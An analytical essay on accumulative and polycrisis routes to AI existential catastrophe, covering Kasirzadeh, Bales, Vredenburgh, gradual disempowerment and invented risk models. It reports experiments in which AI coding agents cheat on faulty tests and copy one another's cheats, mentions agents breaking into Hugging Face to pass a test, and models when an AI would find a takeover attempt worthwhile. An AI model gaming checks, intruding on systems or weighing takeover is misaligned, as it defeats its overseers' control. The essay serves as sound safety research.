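A superintelligence that turned the world into paperclips would also go through these stages. Kasirzadeh sees three differences between the pathways.

| | Decisive pathway | Accumulative pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
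| Spread | Reaches every important system | Follows particular clusters of connected systems |
| Development | Accelerates in one direction, with nothing to check it | Harms interact and wear down society's ability to correct itself |

The paperclip maker acquires computers, which make it more capable and so help it acquire more computers. A typical loop on the accumulative pathway depends on people's reactions instead. A government uses AI to watch its citizens, they resist, and the government responds by watching them more closely, which weakens democracy. The AI in this loop doesn't have to be misaligned, because it may be doing exactly what the government wants. If Kasirzadeh is right, solving the alignment problem would still leave this route to existential catastrophe open.

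### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life, and several kinds of harm have been building up. Their initials spell MISTER:

- **Manipulation.** AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person, and convincing fakes are so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible.
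- **Insecurity.** Criminals use household devices such as smart fridges to mount attacks on power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
- **Surveillance and the erosion of Trust.** Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves in case someone is watching.
- **Economic destabilisation.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one.
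- **Rights infringement.** Governments and companies use AI to profile people unfairly, with little accountability.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and financial markets, already destabilised by AI, collapse. Protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and AI systems in healthcare and communications begin to fail as well. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, in which some combatants may use AI without legal constraints. Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely hard and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility.

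The trigger in this story, a successful attack on the power grids of three continents, is much bigger than the hypothesis requires. Kasirzadeh writes that once systems are fragile enough, a "modest perturbation" could start the cascade, but this attack would be a disaster for a healthy society too. To find out how much the earlier harms contributed, one would have to compare it with the same attack on a world without those harms. The scenario also leaves open who ordered the attack. If an AI system planned it for its own purposes, the story would resemble the takeover scenarios that Kasirzadeh wanted to supplement.

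The earlier harms are more convincing as an explanation of what happens after the power fails. Engineers can repair a grid, but they need supplies, public order and help from abroad, and in the scenario's 2040, distrust and rivalry have made all of these scarce. So the scenario is most plausible as an account of why a society might recover slowly from a very large shock.

### Damage and repair

An invented example shows what the hypothesis depends on. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100. Each year, AI-related shocks remove 12 points and repairs restore 8, so the society loses 4 points a year. A large shock of 40 points destroys it if it has fewer than 40 left. If r is the number of points restored each year, resilience after t years is

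R(t) = 100 − (12 − r)t.

With r = 8, resilience is 40 after 15 years and 36 after 16, so the large shock would then be fatal. In the first year, the same shock would have left the society with more than half its resilience. If repairs rise to 12 points a year, the yearly shocks alone never bring resilience below 40.

| Points restored each year | Years until a shock of 40 is fatal |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8 |
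| 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 31 |
| 11 | 61 |
| 12 | Never |

Whether smaller AI harms add up to an existential catastrophe depends on whether societies repair damage faster than it accumulates. A list of harms, however long, covers only the damage, not the repair. A society that repairs damage only as fast as it accumulates is still vulnerable to repeated large shocks, because it can't recover between them. If its condition starts at 100 points and each shock removes 40, the first leaves it at 60, the second leaves it at 20, and the third destroys it.

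The example so far keeps the rate of repair fixed, but Kasirzadeh expects damage to reduce a society's capacity to correct itself. Suppose each year's repairs add back 12% of current resilience. When resilience is 100, they restore 12 points, exactly enough to balance the yearly damage. If one extra shock lowers resilience to 95, repairs restore only 11.4 points. The shortfall from 100 then grows by 12% a year, so a single small shock puts the society on course for collapse, with resilience falling below 40 after 22 years.

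People might also respond to damage by repairing more. Suppose repairs restore 8 points a year when resilience is 100, plus one extra point for every 10 points lost. Resilience then falls towards 60 and levels off there, because repairs of 12 points a year match the damage. A shock of 40 would leave the society at about 20, badly damaged but able to recover.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh leaves out this kind of response. He points out that feedback in her scenario always makes things worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He finds the same fault in other gradual scenarios. Based on history, he expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people can choose whether to go through.

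The criticism is mostly fair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative pathway allows for temporary recoveries, and citizens in her account resist surveillance, but their resistance only provokes more of it. Still, opposition does not always repair a society. Jedlička himself expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives, and he compares this to a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing. In the example, pushback could raise either the 8 or the 12.

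Nobody knows the real numbers, and there is no agreed unit for measuring a whole society's resilience. Kasirzadeh suggests monitoring for critical thresholds but leaves the method for setting them to other work.

### Would the collapse be permanent?

A society can lose resilience for decades and then collapse without suffering an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation. Covid-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life everywhere.

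Her reply makes a worldwide collapse more plausible, but it does not show that the collapse would last. The pandemic is an awkward example of lasting collapse because the world economy recovered. Interconnection could make recovery harder, since a global collapse might leave no unaffected region to send food and engineers or to preserve industrial skills. But the lack of outside help is at least as much a reason to expect a slow recovery as to expect no recovery.

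Past disasters mostly suggest that people rebuild. Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on a chapter by the philosopher Will MacAskill, gives the example of Hiroshima. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90% of the buildings, yet a bank reopened within days and the city regained its population within a decade. Rome took much longer to recover, and its population did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s, some 1,400 years after the western empire fell.

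Neither case resembles a modern global collapse, because Hiroshima had outside help and, according to the video, no past collapse has killed more than 20% of the world's people. The argument for recovery from something worse depends on what the survivors would have. If 99% of people died, about 80 million would remain, roughly the world's population in 2500 BC. Unlike people then, they would have machines to copy, written knowledge, and probably some engineers and farmers. MacAskill's chapter, as the video summarises it, concludes that they would probably industrialise again, though it might take centuries and they would struggle without enough accessible coal.

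The possibility that a society could recover after losing 99% of its members is a serious problem for the accumulative hypothesis, because the disaster in Kasirzadeh's scenario might well be smaller. Blackouts, crashes and regional wars could kill enormous numbers of people and still leave far more than 80 million alive, which is about 1% of today's population. If recovery from the larger loss is possible, the scenario needs a further reason why recovery would fail.

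Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery and existential risk in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), summarised his findings in a comment on A Happier World's post. He thinks collapse is unlikely to cause extinction or to be unrecoverable, but that neither can be ruled out. He considers it more important to ask what ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be worse than today's. This question is relevant to the accumulative hypothesis because years of surveillance and manipulation might affect which institutions survive a collapse, and a lasting tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if industry recovered.

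Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether a collapse could lead to lasting stagnation, thinks extreme climate change is probably the biggest reason for concern. Temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. If farming became much harder than it was for the first farmers, humanity could be stuck for millennia. This supports Kasirzadeh's conclusion only if AI contributes to severe warming or coincides with it. A polycrisis that combined AI harms with severe warming would therefore be more dangerous than the AI harms alone.

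Recovering once may also not be enough. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, a forum post, disputes the assumption that a civilisation that has rebuilt once can do so as often as it needs to. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* accordingly divides the future into stages, such as pre-industrial and industrial, and considers how civilisation might move between them. If civilisation had a 90% chance of recovering from each collapse, it would have only a 59% chance of recovering from five in a row.

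The most recent work on recovery, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026), is a computer simulation of ten imagined futures for Earth over 1,000 years. Its main subject is how long civilisations stay active enough for astronomers elsewhere to detect them. In the model, a civilisation uses up resources each year and collapses when they run out or when a random disaster strikes. Misaligned AI is one of the dangers that the random disasters represent. After a collapse, the civilisation keeps part of its technology, lies dormant for a number of years, and then regains a fraction of its original resources.

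One of these futures is a low-impact society that starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It then stays dormant for 100 years and recovers 10% of its original stock. Those 60 units last 24 years before the next collapse. As the cycle repeats, the society is active for 384 of the 1,000 years, or about 38% of the time, which is about the lowest figure in the study. If it recovered 20% of its stock each time, it would be active 48% of the time.

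Blanco and colleagues found that the rate at which a civilisation uses resources and the fraction it regains after a collapse consistently affected the outcome most. This resembles the resilience example, where repair matters as much as damage. But the researchers chose most of the model's values by reasoning about each imagined society rather than measuring real ones. Every collapsed civilisation in the model also eventually becomes active again, so the study can show how the speed and extent of recovery matter, but it cannot test whether a collapse would be permanent.

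The accumulative pathway would be more clearly existential if the wars at the end of the scenario killed everyone, for example with engineered pathogens, or if a regime or AI system stayed in power and prevented people from recovering. The second outcome could happen without a collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes humans gradually losing influence to AI. Without either outcome, the evidence supports what Kasirzadeh calls a weaker interpretation of her idea, that accumulated harms could cause a global catastrophe. This would still matter to people who care mainly about extinction, because such a catastrophe could raise other existential risks.

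### Do the "survival stories" leave this pathway out?

An exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI* was about whether arguments concerning powerful AI can cover slow harms. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne base their four "survival stories", or ways for humanity to survive, on a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "destroy", the philosophers mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

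Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that the survival stories leave out accumulative risk. In the first story, humanity is safe because scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Vredenburgh points out that less powerful systems could still weaken governments, economies and armies if people used them everywhere without suitable safeguards.

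Her analogy is a financial crisis. No single bank set out to wreck the economy, but over decades of deregulation banks kept less and less cash in reserve. As long as a bank that ran short could borrow from another, few failed, so regulators had little cause for alarm. Past a certain point, a shock the system would once have absorbed could bring it down.

The analogy also challenges the hope that an accident will frighten governments into banning dangerous AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think this is more promising than persuading governments by argument. But if systems absorb every shock until they reach a tipping point, there may be no accident beforehand that frightens governments into acting. Vredenburgh recommends tests like those central banks use to find out whether banks could survive a sudden loss.

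She also worries about the precautionary principle, which tells decision-makers to avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Each decision to deploy an AI system may add too little risk to trigger the principle, even though the decisions together add a lot. Suppose each deployment independently carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. A regulator might reasonably approve any one of them, but after 1,000 deployments the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%.

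In *AI Survival Stories – Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that their model covers slow harms because it looks thousands of years ahead. If fairly weak AI systems drove humanity extinct over several centuries, the first survival story would be false, because those systems would have been powerful enough to kill everyone. They add that the speed of a catastrophe does not determine its outcome. AI systems might gather power slowly and then kill everyone at once, while a sudden nuclear war might leave survivors living at subsistence level.

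They accept Vredenburgh's point about precaution as a description of politics, but not as a criticism of the principle. Each year of development makes societies more dependent on AI and a later ban harder to achieve, so a careful decision-maker would take that into account. At some point the total risk would also exceed what the principle allows, even if nobody could say exactly when.

Cappelen and colleagues preserve the model by defining "extremely powerful" as powerful enough to destroy humanity by any route, however slow. This definition is consistent, but under it a scientific barrier that prevented superintelligence would no longer be enough for the first survival story. That story should therefore get a lower probability. In the earlier calculation with even chances, lowering the first story's probability from 50% to 30% would raise the probability of destruction from about 6% to about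 9%.

The third survival story, in which powerful AI systems have harmless goals, has a similar difficulty. Much of the harm in Kasirzadeh's scenario comes from people using AI for surveillance, propaganda or profit, and a system with harmless goals could serve all of these purposes. Cappelen and colleagues also concede that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over the race to build powerful AI before either has built it, an outcome their model does not cover. Vredenburgh's objection therefore does not refute the takeover argument, but it does show that people could still be in danger even if that argument fails.

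### Pathway models

Some researchers have tried to make these stories more precise by mapping the steps from cause to harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six kinds of danger: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and international conflict. Each map has a hazard, an event that releases it, and a consequence.

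For sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI that creates bioweapons and builds drones, and the consequence is extinction. For gradual loss of control, AI systems with general abilities displace human workers until people can no longer afford basic necessities and lose their autonomy. The maps help show where someone could intervene. Developers could stop work on a model nearing a dangerous level of AI research ability, but they would have little reason to withhold a model just because it is good at many jobs. Most measures against gradual loss of control would have to come later, such as making sure that people without work can meet their needs.

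Chin gives the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for the gradual route. A large sell order and the responses of high-frequency trading programs wiped almost a trillion dollars off American share values. The crash took minutes, but traders had spent years handing the market over to automated systems. It is a good example of a slow change leading to an abrupt failure, though not of permanent harm, since prices rebounded within half an hour.

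Chin assigns no probabilities and presents each map as one possible scenario. Chin also maps the dangers one at a time, but notes that several could occur together and produce a polycrisis. In one example, a race to develop AI leads an authoritarian regime to use it for a cyberattack on another system of autonomous weapons. To estimate how much worse the combination would be, a researcher would need to know how strongly each danger affects the others.

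Research on people's everyday use of AI has a similar gap. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to chatbots, which can gradually influence users by adapting to what they say. The paper presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that the process occurs in every system. It also treats accumulative risks as separate from existential ones and deserving of attention, which is a more modest claim than Kasirzadeh's.

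### An experiment on cheating among AI agents

There is much better evidence that bad behaviour can spread from one AI system to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six commercial models, and Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

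The agents had to solve programming problems in which a program could pass one of the tests only by returning a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Agents could respond honestly by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test or by reporting the problem. They cheated if they wrote code that returned the wrong answer to pass the test.

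In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Vaid could find out what made agents cheat by changing the record while keeping the problem the same.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contained only honest work | 4% |
| Record contained an accepted cheat | 94% |
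| An AI reviewer had judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the last one | 70% |
| New problem, after seeing an empty record on the last one | 32% |

Agents also cheated when they had no example to copy. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this largely to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read that sentence, while agents in teams that weren't shown it cheated in 4 of 68.

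Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to study spread over longer distances. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

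Vaid's tests are strong evidence for spread, the second of Kasirzadeh's stages. Testing AI systems one at a time can miss it, because the same model could follow the rule almost always when alone and break it almost always after seeing a teammate get away with cheating. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also exchanged methods, so this general kind of spread happens outside Vaid's tests too.

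But the experiments do not show that such cheating can make a society collapse, since they included no economy or government for it to weaken. The cheats passed faulty programming tests and harmed nobody. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the results leave open how often such behaviour starts in ordinary use or spreads in other kinds of work.

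The damage did not accumulate in the networks either. The accumulative hypothesis requires harms that persist and make the next harm worse, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Habits lasted longer within a single conversation, as the 70% figure shows, but the difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes.

Vaid also found the kind of resistance that Jedlička misses in gradual scenarios. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In a smaller test with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the warning came after the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated.

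The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. About four-fifths of the agents in the study ran on a single OpenAI model. A network that mixed different models might limit cheating better, or its more obedient agents might be too few to make a difference.

A closer test of the accumulative hypothesis would give agents a simulated service that people depend on, such as a hospital or a payment system, and carry damage over from one round to the next. It would also include operators who could find and repair faults. Researchers could then increase the amount of cheating and see whether repairs kept up, which decides the outcome in the resilience example. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations of this general kind. They could show how a service fails, but not whether people could rebuild a civilisation afterwards.

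## Would a society in polycrisis be easier for AI to take over or displace?

A society in polycrisis would probably be easier to take over or displace, at least for AI systems strong enough to overthrow a divided and exhausted society but too weak to overthrow a healthy one. If so, even people who care only about existential catastrophe have a reason to care about polycrisis. Nobody has measured how much easier it would be. The most detailed argument for a link between polycrisis and AI takeover is Bales's threat model, which starts with ordinary harms from AI and can end with AI in control.

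### Bales's starting assumptions

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular disaster could happen. Bales compares it to NASA's planning for space missions, in which engineers study failures that are plausible enough to prepare for, without having to prove that any of them will occur. He gives no probability that polycrisis would lead to catastrophe. The three conditions he assumes at the outset are, more exactly:

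1. Many people and institutions share power. One country may be much stronger than the rest, as the United States was after the Cold War, but nobody can ignore the united opposition of everyone else.
2. Change is fast, but people can keep up with it, at least if they use AI tools and make their institutions more agile.
3. AI agents become common, but none has a goal without limit, and none pursues a harmless-looking goal by radically unexpected means.

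Bales finished the paper in February 2025. The first assumption still holds in late 2026, since no company or government dominates the world.

The second assumption mostly holds, though the Hugging Face attack shows how it could fail. People did keep up with the help of AI tools, as Bales assumed, but the investigators had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack and that they had reason to distrust.

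Half of the third assumption has already proved false. The agents broke into another company to pass a test, which is a radically unexpected way to pursue a harmless-looking goal. The other half holds for now, because the agents were not insatiable. Bales also described language models' hacking abilities as rudimentary, which is no longer true.

These changes don't undermine Bales's conclusion, because he deliberately excluded the most dangerous kind of agent to see what could go wrong without it. But they suggest that takeover could be a danger from the start, as well as a possible result of a polycrisis. Bales allows for takeover later, since his assumptions cover only how the future begins. A polycrisis could then concentrate power or give AI agents the chance to seize it.

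### From separate harms to a weakened society

The threat model consists of three claims, which Bales calls HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE.

HARMS is the claim that AI will do several kinds of damage that are worth considering separately. Malicious people could use AI for cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons. Faulty systems could cause accidents. AI could also lower wages and concentrate wealth in a few countries without anyone intending it. To give a sense of scale, Bales cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

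In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. This supports HARMS, but it is weak evidence about extinction, because $100 billion of damage was enough to count as a catastrophe.

INTERACTION is the claim that these harms will do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales's main reason is that some harms reduce a society's capacity to deal with the others. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a government can handle 100 units of emergency work at a time. A wave of cyberattacks needs 60 units and an epidemic needs 60, so the government could cope with either. If both happen at once, they need 120 units and 20 go undone. If the cyberattacks also disable some government offices and reduce capacity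 to 80, the shortfall doubles to 40. For total need D and capacity C, the shortfall is

max(0, D − C).

Bales describes four ways in which AI could reduce C:

- **A broken social contract.** Unemployment and inequality push more people to seek a place in the elite than the elite can absorb. Those who fail try to overthrow it, with support from a resentful public, and the conflict weakens the state. Bales takes this argument from the historical theories of Peter Turchin and of Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson.
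- **Exhausted capacity.** Governments, companies and charities spend so much effort on some AI harms that they have little left for others. Repeated disasters can also leave people too tired and defeatist to use the resources they have.
- **Elite inaction.** Rich people protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act notice the harm least.
- **Degraded knowledge.** Disinformation leads people to believe false things or to distrust reliable sources, and they can no longer agree on what the problems are.

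The evidence is strongest for exhausted capacity, because Covid-19 took up much of the British government's attention and at its peaks left hospitals with little room for anything else. The evidence on disinformation is weaker, and Bales himself thinks that such campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. Elite inaction explains the neglect of unemployment better than the neglect of takeover, since a gated community would not protect anyone from a hostile AI. But rich people might still ignore the earlier harms that made a takeover easier.

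The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* also supports INTERACTION. The federation held meetings on AI in biology, cyber operations, nuclear security and the armed forces, and a common theme was that risk comes from interactions between these fields. This is informed opinion rather than a measurement of how strong the interactions are.

Interactions can also reduce harm. A dramatic accident might lead governments to regulate AI more carefully, which would limit other dangers. AI could also strengthen governments by helping them run services or defend computer networks. Bales acknowledges these possibilities but sets them aside because he is describing futures in which things go badly. He therefore makes INTERACTION plausible but doesn't show that AI would do more to weaken society's capacity than to strengthen it.

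### Three routes to catastrophe

CATASTROPHE is the claim that the combined harm could cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales sees three main routes.

The first is extreme concentration of power, in which the benefits of AI go to a few people, companies or countries, who use automated armies and surveillance to keep control while everyone else is too divided to stop them. Bales explains that this could happen even if AI also weakens states. AI might weaken some states while strengthening others, or it might weaken a government until a coup succeeds and then help the new rulers build a much stronger one.

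On the second route, people hand over more and more decisions until AI systems run most of society, because any group that refuses loses out to competitors that accept. This can happen without any AI seeking power, even if each one loyally serves a company or country. The results could still be terrible, because the systems might waste resources fighting one another for their owners.

The systems might also pursue whatever is easiest to measure. Universities sometimes judge researchers by how often others cite them. As Bales points out, a researcher who cared only about citations could publish papers with errors so that others would cite them in corrections. An AI system in charge of an economy might similarly raise output with policies that made people's lives worse.

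Neither route leads to an existential catastrophe unless the situation lasts. Bales gives reasons why it might, such as rulers benefiting from it and people losing the skills to take back control. But, as with the accumulative pathway, it is much harder to explain why nobody could ever reverse the situation than how it could arise.

The third route, a takeover by AI systems that seek power, connects polycrisis directly to the danger that worries alignment researchers most.

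### How polycrisis could make takeover easier

Bales takes doubts about AI takeover seriously. An AI would need to be extremely capable to overthrow society as it is now, and it would need to want power very badly to accept the risk of failure. He argues that a polycrisis would lower both requirements.

An AI would need less capability to take over a society in polycrisis because some of the steps toward takeover would already have happened. If power had become concentrated, AI systems working for the most powerful people would start with a great deal of it. If people had handed most decisions to AI, a group of systems might need to do very little to seize the rest. A divided and misinformed public would be slower to recognise the danger and agree on a response. Cotra's takeover scenario, in which governments and armies come to depend on AI agents, would also be more plausible if officials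 were desperate for help.

An AI would also need less desire for power, because an attempt would be less risky. Suppose a system weighs the value of success, G, against the cost of failure, L, which might be people shutting it down or retraining it. If its chance of success is p, it gains on average from an attempt when

pG > (1 − p)L.

For a takeover attempt to seem worthwhile, a system with a 1% chance of success would have to value success more than 99 times as much as it wants to avoid failure, but one with a 10% chance would need to value it only a little over nine times as much. A system that would have behaved well in a stronger society could therefore attempt a takeover in a weaker one. This assumes that AI systems weigh risks this way, which they may not.

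How much polycrisis matters also depends on how capable AI is. Suppose, on an invented scale, that an AI needs a capability of 70 to overthrow a stable society but only 40 to overthrow one in polycrisis.

| AI's capability | Against a stable society | Against a society in polycrisis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Fails | Fails |
| 50 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 90 | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Polycrisis changes the result only when AI capability is between 40 and 70. People who expect AI to take ten years to improve from 20 to 90 have a strong reason to think about polycrisis, because capability might stay in that range for several years. They would have little reason to if they expected the same improvement to take a few weeks.

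A crisis could also make takeover harder because, as Bales notes, it might make people more aware of the dangers of AI and so more wary. He doubts this would offset the loss of capacity to respond, but he gives no evidence on the size of either effect. Wariness could be especially valuable if AI had visibly caused the crisis. If people blamed foreigners or their own government instead, they might turn to AI for protection.

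Disorder could also deprive an AI of the electricity, data centres and specialised chips that today's AI systems depend on. A society with long blackouts and broken supply chains would have less of all three.

The type of crisis matters too. Bales mentions one explanation of why the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America. On this account, power in the south was concentrated, so a single strike could capture much of it, while power in the north was spread among many groups. If AI takeover worked similarly, a crisis that concentrated power would be more dangerous than one that scattered it, even if scattered groups found it harder to organise a common defence.

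### Polycrisis as an existential risk factor

Polycrisis may be one of Ord's *existential risk factors*, which make existential catastrophe more likely or make people less able to respond to it. His main example is war between great powers. Such a war might not destroy humanity's future by itself, but it could lead countries to use nuclear weapons or to develop something worse. An *existential security factor* lowers the probability of catastrophe.

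Ord borrowed the approach from global health, where he had worked earlier. Researchers divide ill health into separate causes such as cancer and heart attacks, but they also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. One can likewise ask how much existential risk would disappear this century if there were no great-power war, or no polycrisis. That estimate overlaps with the estimates for individual dangers, so adding them would count some of the risk twice, just as adding deaths from smoking to deaths from cancer would.

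Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply the idea to AI. They wrote before ChatGPT's release and deliberately considered only systems that existed or that developers already had a clear path to building. They trace how these systems could change the information people receive and the relations between countries, companies and citizens. They connect these changes to dangers that researchers had already identified.

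| Existing danger | How AI could increase it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | An AI arms race turns military, or better cyber-espionage makes a first strike more attractive |
| Pandemics | Misinformation undermines vaccination, and AI helps malicious people to make pathogens |
| Climate change | Misinformation delays action, and training AI uses a lot of energy |
| Misaligned general AI | Developers who are racing neglect safety |
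| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | Almost no effect, except by weakening society's general ability to respond |

One of their examples shows how a fear can help bring about what people fear. Some Americans worry that China will lead in AI and use it to build a dystopia. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that this belief could be dangerous whether or not it is true, because it could encourage an arms race that makes cooperation harder and careless development more likely.

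They also describe a dispute that shows how hard powerful companies can be to regulate. In February 2021, when Australia proposed making technology platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted the country's news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. The two sides eventually reached an agreement.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present these connections as a hypothesis and don't estimate their strength. They also mostly leave out the ways AI could reduce existential risk, such as helping scientists respond to a pandemic. Their paper therefore shows how current AI could be a risk factor, but it cannot establish that AI raises the total risk from other dangers.

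The link from arms races to misaligned AI differs from the one Bales describes. Racing makes it more likely that somebody builds a dangerous system, whereas a weakened society makes it more likely that such a system succeeds. The probability of takeover is the product of the two:

P(takeover) = P(a dangerous system exists) × P(it succeeds, given that it exists).

Modest effects on both probabilities can therefore combine into a large effect on the risk of takeover. If polycrisis doubled the first and raised the second by half, takeover would become three times as likely.

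### When is it better to prevent polycrisis?

Another invented example uses this threefold increase. Suppose the probability of a polycrisis over some period is 0.3. An AI takeover has a probability of 0.02 in a stable society and 0.06 in a society in polycrisis. The total probability of takeover is

0.3 × 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.032.

Preventing the polycrisis would lower the overall probability of takeover from 0.032 to 0.02, a reduction of 0.012. Halving the probability in both kinds of society, perhaps through better alignment methods, would lower it to 0.016, a reduction of 0.016, so the direct approach is better with these numbers. Doing both would lower it to 0.01. This reduction of 0.022 is smaller than the sum of the separate reductions because either measure alone would prevent some of the same takeovers.

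The ranking is easy to reverse. Let q be the probability of polycrisis, s the probability of takeover in a stable society, and c the probability of takeover in polycrisis. Preventing polycrisis saves q(c − s), and halving takeover risk saves half of s + q(c − s). Preventing polycrisis is therefore better when

q(c − s) > s.

The risk that polycrisis adds has to be greater than the risk a stable society would face. The table changes one input at a time.

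| Inputs | Total probability of takeover | Saved by preventing polycrisis | Saved by halving takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Polycrisis has probability 0.6 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Takeover in polycrisis has probability 0.12 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Takeover in a stable society has probability 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.0265 |
| Takeover in polycrisis has probability 0.01 | 0.017 | −0.003 | 0.0085 |

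The fourth row might describe AI so capable that the state of society hardly matters. In the last row, polycrisis makes people so wary, or damages so much computing equipment, that it lowers the probability of takeover. Preventing polycrisis would then make takeover slightly more likely, but polycrisis would do too much harm in other ways to be recommended as a safety measure.

All this assumes that polycrisis itself causes the difference between 0.02 and 0.06. If an arms race between countries caused both the polycrisis and careless AI development, ending the polycrisis would remove only part of the danger. If the race accounted for half of the difference, preventing polycrisis would reduce the risk by only 0.006.

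The comparison also leaves out feasibility. No government could prevent polycrisis completely, and reducing its probability from 0.3 to 0.2 would lower the overall risk by only 0.004. Nobody has a proven method of halving takeover risk either. Neither Bales nor Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give probabilities, so the example can show which inputs people need to argue about, but not which approach is better in reality.

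### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Bales cites for his second route, describes how humanity could lose control even if no AI system tries to seize it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures that ruined their members would have died out with them.

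AI could remove a government's need for its citizens' work. A government that gets most of its money by taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Changes in one part of society also make changes in others harder to resist. People might ask the state to protect their jobs, for example, but companies that profit from replacing them could use those profits to influence politicians and public opinion.

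Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent people from losing influence. They think this loss would be permanent and could end in extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well and might lose the power to claim them.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. He thinks the most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power rather than none. If AI takes every job, wages disappear, but the owners of capital still receive income and can use aligned AI to invest it. People with money also decide which films, books and ideas succeed, even if AI produces them all. And the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about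 to lose control.

In rough notes based on a couple of days' work, Davidson guesses that everyone being disempowered despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

His argument about capital would comfort few people, because most people in the world own very little capital. It leads to a different conclusion about who would end up in control, but it doesn't show that ordinary people would keep any influence. Bales would still count the result as a possible existential catastrophe if it lasted.

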